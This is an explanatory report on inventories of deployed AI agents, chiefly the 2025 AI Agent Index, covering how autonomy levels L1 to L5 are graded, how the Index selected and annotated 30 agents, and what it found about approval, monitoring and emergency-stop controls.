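# What inventories of deployed AI agents show about autonomy and human oversight

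## What an inventory of AI agents records, and how autonomy is graded

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal with limited human involvement. The tools are mostly everyday software, such as a web browser, a file system, an email account or a company's customer database. Given dates and a budget for a trip to Lisbon, an agent can search the airlines' sites, compare fares, fill in the passenger form and pay. A chatbot given the same request returns text about flights, and the traveller still has to book one.

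An inventory of AI agents records the same information about each system: who makes it, which AI model it runs on, which tools it can use, which actions need a person's permission, and how a person can stop it. Academic researchers compile the AI Agent Index, a public inventory whose 2024 edition covered 67 systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026; "the Index" from here on) documents 30 systems in more depth. Companies and governments also keep registers of the agents they run themselves.

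### From chatbot to agent

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and define agents as systems that can pursue increasingly complex goals across several domains with limited external control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, count any software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment. Staufer and colleagues test each candidate for a set of properties instead of choosing a definition.

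Most current agents are built around a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. A foundation model on its own only turns input into output. To act, it needs additional software, which developers call scaffolding. The model produces a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a web page. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. Each use of a tool is called a tool call, and booking one flight may take dozens. Many products connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Any tool that supports MCP can connect to any agent that supports it.

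The most important difference between agents and chatbots is how they can cause harm. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can cause harm directly, for example by breaking into a website, whereas a chatbot typically does so through a person who acts on its output, such as by running malicious code it wrote. Some products are both chatbots and agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent answers questions and operates websites from the same chat window, so users may not foresee which requests will lead to actions with real consequences.

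### Why people want lists

Staufer and colleagues started with questions that had no clear public answers: who develops the most influential agents, where companies deploy them, how developers build and test them, and what guardrails they have. Interest in agents was high despite these gaps. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but they warn about hype and conflicts of interest.

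Regulators need to tell agents apart. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that rules that ignore degrees of autonomy will hold very different systems to the same standards, and so will either burden harmless systems or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. Buyers need information about the specific agent, because a developer's safety report on a foundation model contains little information about an agent that another company has built on it with its own tools and permissions. A buyer who relies on that report may get false assurance. Companies that make agents also have a practical reason to distinguish them, because their products increasingly work with other companies' agents. Feng and colleagues note that a system made up entirely of agents that wait for instructions would stall, and that one made up entirely of fully autonomous agents might be hard to steer, debug or audit.

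### Model, software, product, deployment

An entry in an inventory can describe a foundation model, the software around it, a product or a deployment, and readers easily confuse the four. The software gives the general-purpose foundation model tools, memory and permissions. The product is the package that a company sells under a name. The deployment is one customer's use of that product, with particular data, triggers and approval settings.

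HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for their own workflows, shows how much the last two can differ. OpenAI supplies the models, and HubSpot supplies the templates and the connections to business data. The customer fills in the template and decides whether to keep the default setting, which requires approval for the agent's actions. Suppose two firms set up the same template to write to customers. The first keeps the default, and a sales clerk reads every message before it goes out. The second connects the agent to a trigger, so that a change in the customer database starts it in the background, and the messages go out without anyone reading them. Both firms have the same model, software and product, but only the first has a person in the loop, meaning someone who takes part while the task is under way.

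HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will use Breeze, and those customers cannot inspect how the OpenAI model behind it behaves. An inventory of products can therefore record the range of settings on offer, but not which ones a given customer chose.

### Five levels, from operator to observer

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' internal agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. The carmakers' levels of driving automation are a similar scale. Both the framework and the Index adopt the scale of Feng and colleagues.

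Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and can be another AI agent. Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form and carry out an intention and grows with the tools an agent has. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency.

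The scale has five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user.

| Level and user's role | Controls the agent must offer | Examples from Feng and colleagues, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | User does the planning; agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other; shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
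| L3, consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4, approver | Approval requests for consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | Emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels of autonomy with a request for a research report on the economic impact of generative AI. They keep the model, tools and computer constant and vary only the user's role. The user's role changes in the same way when the task is a work trip to Lisbon, where money is at stake.

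At L1 the traveller runs the whole process. She chooses the dates, opens the airline's site and decides what to look at next. The agent can summarise the fare rules when she asks, or suggest a search filter, but it does not act until she accepts. She also makes the choices of taste, such as whether to take an early or a late flight.

An L2 agent drafts an itinerary, and the traveller edits it directly. She deletes the second night, chooses the hotel herself and leaves the flights to the agent. The two then work in parallel and can see each other's progress. If the agent keeps retrying a sold-out fare, she can take over the browser and finish the purchase herself. User and agent communicate more often at L2 than at any other level, and the need for a good interface is also greatest there.

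At L3, the agent does most of the planning and the work, but asks the traveller about things she knows better, such as whether she minds a stopover or needs a hotel within walking distance of the meeting. She may no longer be able to take over or rewrite the itinerary herself, but she can pause the agent, send it a message and have it redo a step.

The L4 agent contacts the traveller only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. She can set conditions before it starts, for example that any payment above €100 needs her consent. The agent shows her its plan without waiting for comments, picks a flight and a hotel, and asks her to approve the purchase. An L3 agent would have asked what kind of hotel she wanted. Feng and colleagues note that disengaged users may approve L4 requests without reading them, and that an agent cannot always identify which actions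 are consequential. For example, a non-refundable €90 ticket would not need the traveller's consent under her €100 rule.

At L5 she makes the request and receives the bookings. If one hotel rejects her card, the agent tries another payment route or another hotel. She can follow the activity log, but she cannot tell the agent that she dislikes the neighbourhood. She can only shut it down completely, which could leave her with a paid flight and no room. Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen after a user shuts the agent down. They concede that the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They see a better case for it in closed test environments, or where a user's intervention would demonstrably make the result worse.

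### Does L5 leave an off switch?

Feng and colleagues write that every L5 agent must have an emergency switch that shuts off all of its activity. This switch is an exception to their statement that an L5 agent comes with no means for user involvement. A reader of later summaries could conclude that L5 agents have no such switch.

The annotation guide for the Index keeps only the first half, describing L5 as "user as observer, no means for user involvement". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* similarly leaves the user able only to monitor. Feng co-wrote both the scale and the Index, so the Index's wording is more likely an abbreviation than a change of mind. The Index records emergency stops in a separate field, so the autonomy level has to be read together with that field. HubSpot Breeze reaches L5 in the Index when a trigger starts it, but Staufer and colleagues found no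 documented way to stop it. Such a control may exist without appearing in public documents. If none exists, Breeze lacks the one control that Feng and colleagues require at L5, and their scale has no level for an agent that its user cannot stop.

Readers may also confuse the role names in Feng and colleagues' scale, which describe the user, with those in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which describe the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, presents the two scales side by side. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

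### What autonomy leaves out

An L4 agent with access to a test account gets the same grade as one with access to a company's bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with this by grading agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5.

In their version, autonomy runs from a system that acts only as its principal (the person or body it acts for) dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its environment. They derive it from the strength of the agent's impact and whether the environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. The grade behaves like a sum in which limited, intermediate and comprehensive impact count 1, 2 and 3, a mediated environment adds 1 and a physical one adds 2, except that an agent that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. Goal complexity rises from a single goal the agent pursues directly to goals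 it has to break into many parts, put in order and balance against each other. Generality is the breadth of tasks, from one game to the whole range of human cognitive work.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel work out profiles for four systems, all of them old by now but well known.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
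| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude with tools have the same level of autonomy, but people would supervise them differently because AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude can operate a computer. Each of the other dimensions informs a different decision. Efficacy is a rough guide to how much damage an agent could do. Goal complexity affects whether a person can check the work at all, since a long plan full of trade-offs is harder to judge than a summary that can be compared with its source. Generality affects whether rules for a single sector are enough. An agent's profile can also change while its foundation model stays the same, because new tools or a new environment can raise its efficacy considerably.

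The efficacy scale is hard to apply to software agents. In a mediated environment, every effect on the world passes through a human being, and a physical environment consists of tangible objects. An agent that buys a plane ticket through an airline's programming interface fits neither class, and nor does most of what the agents in the Index do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude's environment mainly in the mediated class and add that Claude can also act more directly, which acknowledges the problem but doesn't solve it.

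The two autonomy scales also don't match number for number. Staufer and colleagues treat Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3, at which a system performs most tasks but relies on its principal for critical decisions, as equivalent to L2, though its wording is closer to L3. The mismatch is larger at the top of the scales. *Defining AI Agents* repeats Jovanović and Campbell's view that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation, while the Index places some browser agents at L5. Both can be right, because an agent reaches L5 if it completes its user's request alone, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level requires independence in all tasks.

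### Available and exercised autonomy

Many products cover several levels. The Index places Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work, at L1 to L4. In plan mode, it resembles a simple chatbot. With auto-approve on, it can plan and carry out a chain of tool calls without asking for permission at each step.

Available autonomy is the most independence that a product's settings allow. The Index rates Claude Code's available autonomy as L4. Exercised autonomy is how independently an agent works in use, which depends on what people switch on, what they delegate and how closely they watch. An inventory that researchers build from documents records available autonomy. For platforms such as Breeze, the Index's annotators described the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure.

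Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs of millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds without human intervention, and for more than 45 minutes at the 99.9th percentile.

Documents can also overstate human oversight. A product that requests approval for every payment is L4 according to its documentation, but if its user clicks yes without reading, no one is checking the payments. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an L4 agent is about as dangerous as an L5 agent when a single approval is all that keeps it from doing the same things. Human oversight therefore depends both on the means people have to approve, watch, correct or stop an agent and on how they use them.

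Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy by experiment. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the tasks, adding approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate. The least involvement it needs determines its level. This would replace a developer's description with observed behaviour, but the result would depend on the agent's skill and the difficulty of the tasks as well as on its design. An agent designed to run alone would be graded below L5 if it failed without help, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. The procedure also would not measure exercised autonomy, because a tester who helps only when necessary is not a typical customer.

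Evidence about available and exercised autonomy comes from six kinds of source:

- Documents, such as manuals, product pages and system cards (developers' reports on a system's capabilities, risks and safety tests), describe the settings and controls on offer.
- Registers list the agents that a company or government has in use, as far as its staff know of them and report them.
- Public code and tool listings reveal what agents can reach and change.
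- Usage logs capture how long agents run, what they do and when people step in, usually for one company's products.
- Surveys, interviews and experiments show how people supervise agents, and how well.
- Incident reports cover cases in which controls failed or nobody used them.

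## How the AI Agent Index selects and describes agents

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), describes 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024, from programming assistants to software that controls robots. The second edition has a cutoff date of 31 December 2025 and a considerably different design. Five of its nine authors had worked on the first.

### The 2024 edition

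Between August 2024 and January 2025, Casper and colleagues looked for candidates in web searches, academic papers, existing lists of agents and the leaderboards of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). They assessed each candidate with a decision graph based on four properties: the system can reach a goal without exact instructions, its actions affect the world with little human mediation, it behaves as if it pursues an objective, and it can make a plan and carry it out step by step.

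Candidates also had to be commercial products, or open-source software that worked competitively off the shelf. The graph excluded foundation models on their own, most toolkits for building agents, and anything with no more agency than the ChatGPT of the time, which could search the web and summarise the results. The last step of the graph allowed some discretion, which Casper and colleagues used only to include systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner.

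The AI Agent Index describes each system on an "agent card" with 33 fields, from the developer's country to procedures for shutting the system down. Different versions of the same system share a card. Casper and colleagues asked developers to comment on the draft cards, and 36% replied.

The 67 systems in the index varied widely. Academic groups had built 18 of them, and 50 specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. Casper and colleagues sometimes found it hard to decide whether a system met their criteria, and they wrote that the field is hard to classify cleanly. They advised later surveys to limit either breadth or depth, for instance by including only systems that are highly agentic or expected to have a large impact on society.

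Staufer and colleagues followed that advice and included fewer systems, because they expected the most widely deployed agents to affect the wider ecosystem most. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, they also revised the fields used to describe agents, keeping 9 unchanged, making 16 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, adding 16 new ones and deleting 8.

Comparing the two editions is therefore a poor way to measure change over time. The drop from 67 systems to 30 reflects stricter criteria, not a shrinking market. For example, Casper and colleagues left IBM's watsonx out of the first edition because it had no more agency than ChatGPT, but the 2025 edition includes watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for business agents. IBM's products may well have changed between editions, but the inclusion criteria also changed.

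### From 95 candidates to 30 entries

Staufer and colleagues searched for candidates by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in their research modes, questions such as which currently available agents were the most significant. They compared the answers with the 2024 edition, a Princeton leaderboard and AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 systems, and consulted two experts on the Chinese industry. This produced 95 candidates.

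A list that starts from suggestions by chatbots, experts and existing lists favours products that people already write about. Ten of the final 30 also come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose chatbots supplied the chatbot suggestions. Those ten would very probably have qualified anyway, since all three companies easily meet the impact criteria. An obscure product was less likely to be included, because one of these sources had to mention it first.

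Staufer and colleagues then screened the candidates against ten criteria in three groups.

| Group | Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (all four) | Autonomy | Reaches at least L2, where user and agent plan and carry out the work together |
| | Goal complexity | Accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own |
| | Environmental interaction | Has write access to a computer and can choose its tools |
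| | Generality | Handles loosely specified instructions and adapts to new tasks |
| Impact (any one) | Public interest | At least 10,000 Google searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for an open-source project |
| | Market significance | Developer worth at least $1 billion |
| | Developer significance | Developer belongs to the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index or the Frontier Model Forum, or has signed one of two sets of safety commitments |
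| Practicality (all three) | Public availability | Open to the public, so no internal tools or limited previews |
| | Deployability | Works with little configuration and no software engineering |
| | General purpose | Can do general tasks in practice, however the developer advertises it |

In the agency group, the write access requirement is harder to meet than the requirement of three tool calls. A chatbot that searches the web and summarises the results may make several tool calls, but it doesn't meet the write access requirement because it changes nothing outside the conversation.

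The impact criteria are weaker evidence of impact. None of them counts users or deployments, and two of the three concern the developer instead of the product. A little-used agent from a company worth $1 billion meets the criteria, while the same agent from a small firm would need enough searches or stars, or a place on one of the membership lists. Search figures also favour consumer products, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, because few employees search by name for an agent built into their company's HR software. They used GPT-5.2 to generate additional search terms, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. The Index therefore lists prominent agents, which may not be the most used ones.

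When a case was unclear, the annotators filled in the whole entry before deciding. When a company sold both ready-made agents and a tool for building similar ones, they combined the two in one entry. They listed products for different audiences separately, so OpenAI has five entries and Google has three.

The final 30 agents consist of 12 chat applications with tools, 13 platforms for business workflows and 5 browser agents, a category that also includes agents that operate a phone or a desktop. The classification depends on the interface and isn't always clear-cut. The AI Agent Index website lists the product Browser Use under enterprise, while the text of the paper treats it as a browser agent. Because the browser group has only five products, moving one in or out changes its percentages noticeably.

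### Why Claude Code is in and GitHub Copilot is out

Claude Code passes every part of the test, although Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent. It can edit files, run commands on the user's computer and connect to other tools through MCP. Its autonomy ranges from L1 to L4, and the required level is L2. It needed to meet only one of the three impact criteria but meets them all: it had 348,625 searches in its peak month, Anthropic is valued at $183 billion, and Anthropic belongs to the relevant groups.

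Staufer and colleagues counted Claude Code as general-purpose, the only point in real doubt, because it can use code to carry out general tasks. For example, a user could ask it to rename the scanned invoices in a folder and enter the amounts in a spreadsheet. It would write and run a short program to do this, and the user would not have to read any of the code.

The agent version of GitHub Copilot was also among the 95 candidates, but Staufer and colleagues left it out as a narrow, coding-only agent. GitHub describes the current product as autonomous, and it can take on a reported software problem, research the existing code, plan the changes and make them. It would probably pass the tests for autonomy, tool calls and write access, and its owner, Microsoft, is worth far more than $1 billion.

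According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can change only the repository (the project folder) its task belongs to, and it opens exactly one pull request per task. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which developers can review before they adopt it. With these limits, the agent could save a spreadsheet of invoices only in a software project.

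The boundary is still a matter of degree. Claude Code, too, can write only to the folder where its user starts it and to that folder's subfolders, but the user can start it in any folder on the computer. Customers can also connect Copilot to more sources through MCP. Two other products with roots in programming, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are in the Index, while Cursor, Devin and Replit Agent are not. The published list of candidates shows which products were included but does not give a reason for each exclusion. Outsiders can therefore reapply the criteria, but they can't check individual decisions against a written explanation.

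### How seven people filled in 1,350 cells

The Index has 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, which makes 1,350 cells. Four fields hold selection data, such as search volume. The other 41 cover the product, the company behind it, technical design, autonomy and control, behaviour towards other systems, and safety. Completed cells average 14 words, so most are short notes with links to sources.

The AI Agent Index divided annotation among seven of its authors by category of field rather than by agent. This makes it more likely that "approval required" means the same thing for a browser as for a sales platform. The drawback is that no annotator had to form a view of a product as a whole.

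At least one other annotator reviewed each cell. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 cells (2.7%) and resolved them by discussion. This low figure doesn't measure how often two people would independently reach the same answer, because reviewers tend to accept a plausible note that is already there. It also combines many cells that leave little room for disagreement, such as a company's legal name, with cells that require judgement, such as the choice between L3 and L4.

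Staufer and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to look for errors. For each cell, the model searched the web for primary sources. A second request turned the results into a proposed annotation with a confidence rating and a list of any differences from the original. An annotator compared the two versions, checked the sources and made the final decision. The check could find a help page that a person had missed, but it was not blind, because the prompts included the existing annotation. The model could also access only the public web.

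Staufer and colleagues wrote to the companies, which were best placed to correct the entries, on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January 2026. By publication, 23% had replied in some form, and only 4 of the 30 agents had received substantive comments. The response rate was 36% in the previous edition. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to the new criteria, which removed most of the academic groups that had answered readily. The Christmas holidays may also have reduced the number of replies. A company's silence does not confirm its entry, and most of the Index rests on the annotators' reading alone.

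Staufer and colleagues published the paper in June 2026 in the peer-reviewed proceedings of ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They archived every web page the Index links to, so readers can check an annotation even after a company rewrites its documentation.

### "None found" and "None"

The Index labels an empty field "None found" if the annotators found no public information, and "None" if they confirmed that the thing itself is absent. "Not applicable" marks fields that make no sense for a product, such as the parent company of an independent firm.

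Suppose a hospital is choosing between two agents for its appointment system. The first agent's field for emergency stops contains "None", which means there is no way to stop it, so the hospital should probably choose a different agent. "None found" in the second agent's field means only that the developer has not publicly described such a control, so the hospital should ask the developer about it before buying.

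The 2025 annotation guide reserved "None found" for cases where annotators were confident that the information did not exist, and had them use "UNSURE" for information that might exist somewhere. "None found" is therefore good evidence about what a company publishes but weak evidence about what it does. In the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" when they found no public information, so "None" in that edition does not have the stricter 2025 meaning.

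The distinction affects the 227 of the Index's 1,350 cells that contain no information. It is easy to lose in summaries, where "no documented stop option" can become "no stop option".

### The entry for Claude Code

Staufer and colleagues reprint the Claude Code entry in their paper as a sample because it has no empty fields. The entry is also online as the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page. Five of its fields deal with autonomy and control.

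| Field | What the annotators had to look for | What they recorded for Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | A level or range on the scale from L1 to L5 | L1 to L4: close to a simple chatbot in plan mode; takes several steps without approval in auto-approve mode, and asks for clarification as needed |
| User approval | Which actions need approval, whether one approval covers later actions, and whether the user can revoke it | Permission for running commands, editing files, and reading files outside the starting folder |
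| Execution monitoring | How users can see what the agent does, live or afterwards | A visible but summarised account of the model's reasoning, with a list of the tasks in progress |
| Emergency stop | Controls for stopping or aborting the agent | The user can pause or stop it at any time |
| Usage monitoring | Tracking of activity and usage patterns | The user can see how much context (the text the model can take into account at once) the agent has used |

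The first two rows have to be read together. The approval field in the second row describes what happens when the agent asks for permission, but at the upper end of the autonomy range, the user has told it not to ask. Someone who read only the second row would think a person approves every edit.

Even this unusually complete entry does not record whether one approval also covers later actions or whether a user can withdraw it, although the annotators were supposed to establish both. This matters for human oversight because approving all edits for the rest of a session gives the agent much more freedom than approving a single file edit. The entry records that the user can stop the agent, but not what then happens to a half-finished task.

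### What the method does to the results

Staufer and colleagues worked from documentation, websites, demos, published papers and company policies. They opened accounts to look at the interface where they could, but ran no experiments. For example, they did not test how an agent identifies itself to a website. For open-source agents, they relied on the documentation instead of analysing the code. They point out in their ethics statement that the Index therefore reveals no new vulnerabilities to attackers.

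The choice can distort the Index's findings in both directions. Staufer and colleagues concede that the Index may understate what developers do about safety, because a company that tests its agent thoroughly but publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test at all. The Index may also overstate how much control users have, because an approval step can appear in the manual but fail in practice. Casper and colleagues add that developers could respond to an index with perfunctory disclosures that fill its fields without making anything safer, which was one of their reasons for not giving companies scores.

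The AI Agent Index rates platforms by the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. This suits its stated aim of covering highly agentic systems, and regulators have good reason to ask what a product permits. The resulting autonomy levels may be higher than a survey of actual customers would find, since a platform rated L5 would keep that rating even if every customer left approvals on. The annotators also noted the default settings. "Readily" is open to interpretation, because an afternoon of configuration is much harder for a small business without technical staff than for an IT department.

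The practicality criteria also exclude agents that companies use only internally, because outsiders cannot evaluate them. Staufer and colleagues note that the agents inside leading AI companies are much more opaque than those on sale. They also excluded specialised agents to concentrate on those with the broadest impact. The candidates without an entry include Harvey's agents for lawyers, as well as Devin and Replit Agent, which Feng and colleagues had used to illustrate L4 and L3 respectively. Specialised coding agents are probably the most serious omission, since Anthropic's usage logs suggest that people use agents most for programming. Small developers are also largely absent, and Staufer and colleagues warn that newer or smaller agents may carry risks that the Index does not capture.

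Language limits the index less than it did in the first edition, which included only systems described in English. For the 2025 edition, one author led the work on Chinese agents, and two native speakers checked the coverage of Chinese safety frameworks, including those published only in Mandarin. The annotators may still have missed documentation in other languages, in which case a developer that publishes its safety policy only in Korean, for example, would appear less transparent than it is.

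These choices limit what the totals mean, though they don't make the individual entries wrong. The 30 agents are not a random sample, so a statement such as "20 of 30 agents support MCP" describes only those 30 products. Each product also counts once, whether it has millions of users or a few hundred. Staufer and colleagues considered using language models to cover many more systems, but preferred a smaller number of entries that people had checked.

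The entries also go out of date quickly. The Index entry for Claude Code cites no model report newer than the one for Opus 4.5, and it lacks auto mode, a permission setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* later introduced as a research preview for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how users can now press two keys during a session to switch between manual approval, automatic acceptance of edits, plan mode and auto mode. A company's administrators can disable auto mode for their staff, so the agent may have more autonomy available with some users than with others.

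## What the AI Agent Index found about autonomy and human control

At the end of 2025, an agent's autonomy depended largely on the type of product. Staufer and colleagues found that chat assistants mostly worked at autonomy levels L1 to L3, where the user directs the work or at least advises on it. Browser agents worked at L4 to L5, where the user approves a few steps or only watches. Enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build their own agents, were rated L1 to L2 while a person designs an agent and L3 to L5 once it is running.

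Chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT have lower autonomy because they carry out one set of actions in response to a prompt and then wait for the next prompt. This pause works as an approval step. The AI Agent Index rates ChatGPT's autonomy at L1 to L2 because complex tasks take several exchanges and the user does the planning.

But the range L1 to L3 doesn't fit all 12 products in the chat category. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent both reach L4. Within an ordinary assistant, Staufer and colleagues put regular chat at L1 but "deep research", a mode for longer research tasks, at L3 to L5. The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", including the chat products Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Codex.

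A user gives a browser agent a whole task at once, such as ordering the week's groceries, and the agent clicks through web pages until it has finished. Staufer and colleagues identify two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, as ones that users cannot easily steer before the task is done. By the website's classification, only one of the five fits that description. Two of the others, ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon, let users watch critical actions live.

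The AI Agent Index website also states that autonomy levels are rising as companies release more agents. The Index is weak evidence for a trend because it describes all 30 products as of a single date. Readers can compare newer products with older ones, but several of the older products gained their agent features through recent updates.

### Why enterprise platforms get two grades

The lower grade applies to the design of an agent, and the higher grade applies to the resulting agent. During design, a person chooses the triggers, actions and guardrails, often on a visual canvas, and in 8 of the 13 platforms an AI helps with this.

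Suppose a furniture wholesaler receives about 30 emails a day from shops that want refunds for damaged goods. An employee describes the job to the platform's AI assistant, which proposes the steps. She deletes one, adds a limit of €200 per refund, tests the agent on some old emails and switches it on. Up to this point she has either directed the work or shared it with the AI, which corresponds to autonomy levels L1 to L2.

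At ten past two the next morning, when nobody at the wholesaler is awake, an email arrives from a shop. The platform detects the message and starts the agent with the email's text as input. The model produces a tool call that looks up the order, and the result goes back to the model. It then produces three more calls, which pay a refund of €180, update the customer's record and send a reply.

In a chat, the person who made the request is usually at the screen, so the agent can ask them questions. Here the request arrived by email, so under Feng and colleagues' definition the user would arguably be the shop, which can't see the wholesaler's database or stop the agent. The employee can intervene at this stage only if she set up a way to do so beforehand. She could have the agent consult her when it is unclear who caused the damage (L3), or hold every refund until she approves it (L4). If she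 does neither, the agent runs at L5.

Approving a design is also different from approving an action. The employee checked her rule once, against a few old emails, and it now applies to every email that arrives, including kinds she never thought of. A shop could split a €900 claim into five emails claiming €180 each, and all five would fall under her limit.

Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose agents often run on triggers with no person involved during the task: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. The list is probably incomplete, because it omits HubSpot Breeze, which their own case study places at L5 when a trigger starts it.

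### What people can approve, watch and stop

The AI Agent Index counts very different kinds of oversight. Some controls let a person prevent an action, while others only help a person notice it.

| Control | Agents (of 30) | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before file edits and commands | 3 | Prevent a change before the agent makes it |
| Approval only for steps such as logins and payments | 4 | Prevent those steps, but not the ones in between |
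| Live watch mode | 5 | Notice a mistake as it happens and step in |
| Detailed trace with visible reasoning | 10 | Notice what the agent did, and find what needs repair |
| Summarised reasoning, no detailed tool trace | 6 | Notice a misunderstanding, but perhaps not its effects |
| Documented pause or stop | 20 | Prevent any further steps |
| No documented stop despite autonomous execution | 4 | Nothing that the public documents describe |

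The three agents that ask before editing files or running commands are tools for developers. Asking this often makes sense for them because one wrong command can delete a folder. A browser agent that asked before every click would be slower than doing the errand by hand, so four agents ask only at steps such as logins and payments. Those checks miss much of what can go wrong on the web. For example, an agent tidying an inbox could delete an important email without asking.

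The AI Agent Index describes two common patterns with these counts, and a full count would show that more than seven of the 30 agents have some form of approval. HubSpot Breeze, for example, requires approval by default but is neither a developer tool nor a browser agent.

Watch modes depend on the user's attention. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it advised users to monitor the agent. The software developer Simon Willison commented that the main defence against malicious web pages seemed to be the user watching carefully at all times.

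If the furniture wholesaler later finds that the agent has paid the wrong shop, a detailed trace could show which order the agent looked up and what it changed, while a summary might show only that it had processed a return. Ten agents have detailed traces, six have summaries, and the other 14 have neither on record. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. These agents are the most likely to work while nobody is watching, so a record matters more for them than for a chat assistant.

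Usage statistics can reveal problems that no single trace would. Each of 90 refunds might look reasonable, but 90 in one day would be alarming for a firm that normally gets 30 requests a day. Twelve of the agents provide no usage monitoring or only notify users who have reached their usage limit.

Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others run autonomously without one: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Staufer and colleagues do not break down the other six. Some enterprise platforms only let users stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. If the wholesaler also uses agents to confirm orders and schedule deliveries, stopping a faulty refund agent could halt those agents too, so staff may hesitate to do it.

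Users may be able to stop an agent even when the entry is missing. Alibaba and n8n both publish the source code of their agent software, and anyone who runs it on their own machine can presumably shut it down, regardless of the documentation. But shutting it down this way is a poor substitute for a stop button, because it may leave a task half done with no indication of where it broke off.

None of the controls in the table can undo what an agent has already done. Stopping the refund agent after the second tool call prevents the update and the reply, but the €180 has already been paid. The employee could use a trace to see what to reverse, but she would have to reverse it herself, and she couldn't take back an email the agent had already sent. The Index has no field for whether users can undo an agent's actions, so readers can't use it to tell an agent that saves a copy of every file before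 changing it from one that overwrites the original.

### ChatGPT Agent

Staufer and colleagues examine one product of each type in more depth, choosing by public interest and avoiding two products from the same company. Their example of a chat product, ChatGPT Agent, has many controls. It works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with a browser and a terminal that has limited network access. A bad command therefore shouldn't damage the user's machine, but the agent can still place real orders on shopping websites.

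The AI Agent Index's page on *ChatGPT Agent* places the agent at autonomy levels L2 to L4, and it can move through the whole range within one task. At L2, the user can take over and later hand control back, and the agent can hand control to the user. At L3, the agent can ask for feedback. At L4, it can in some cases go ahead if the user does not answer.

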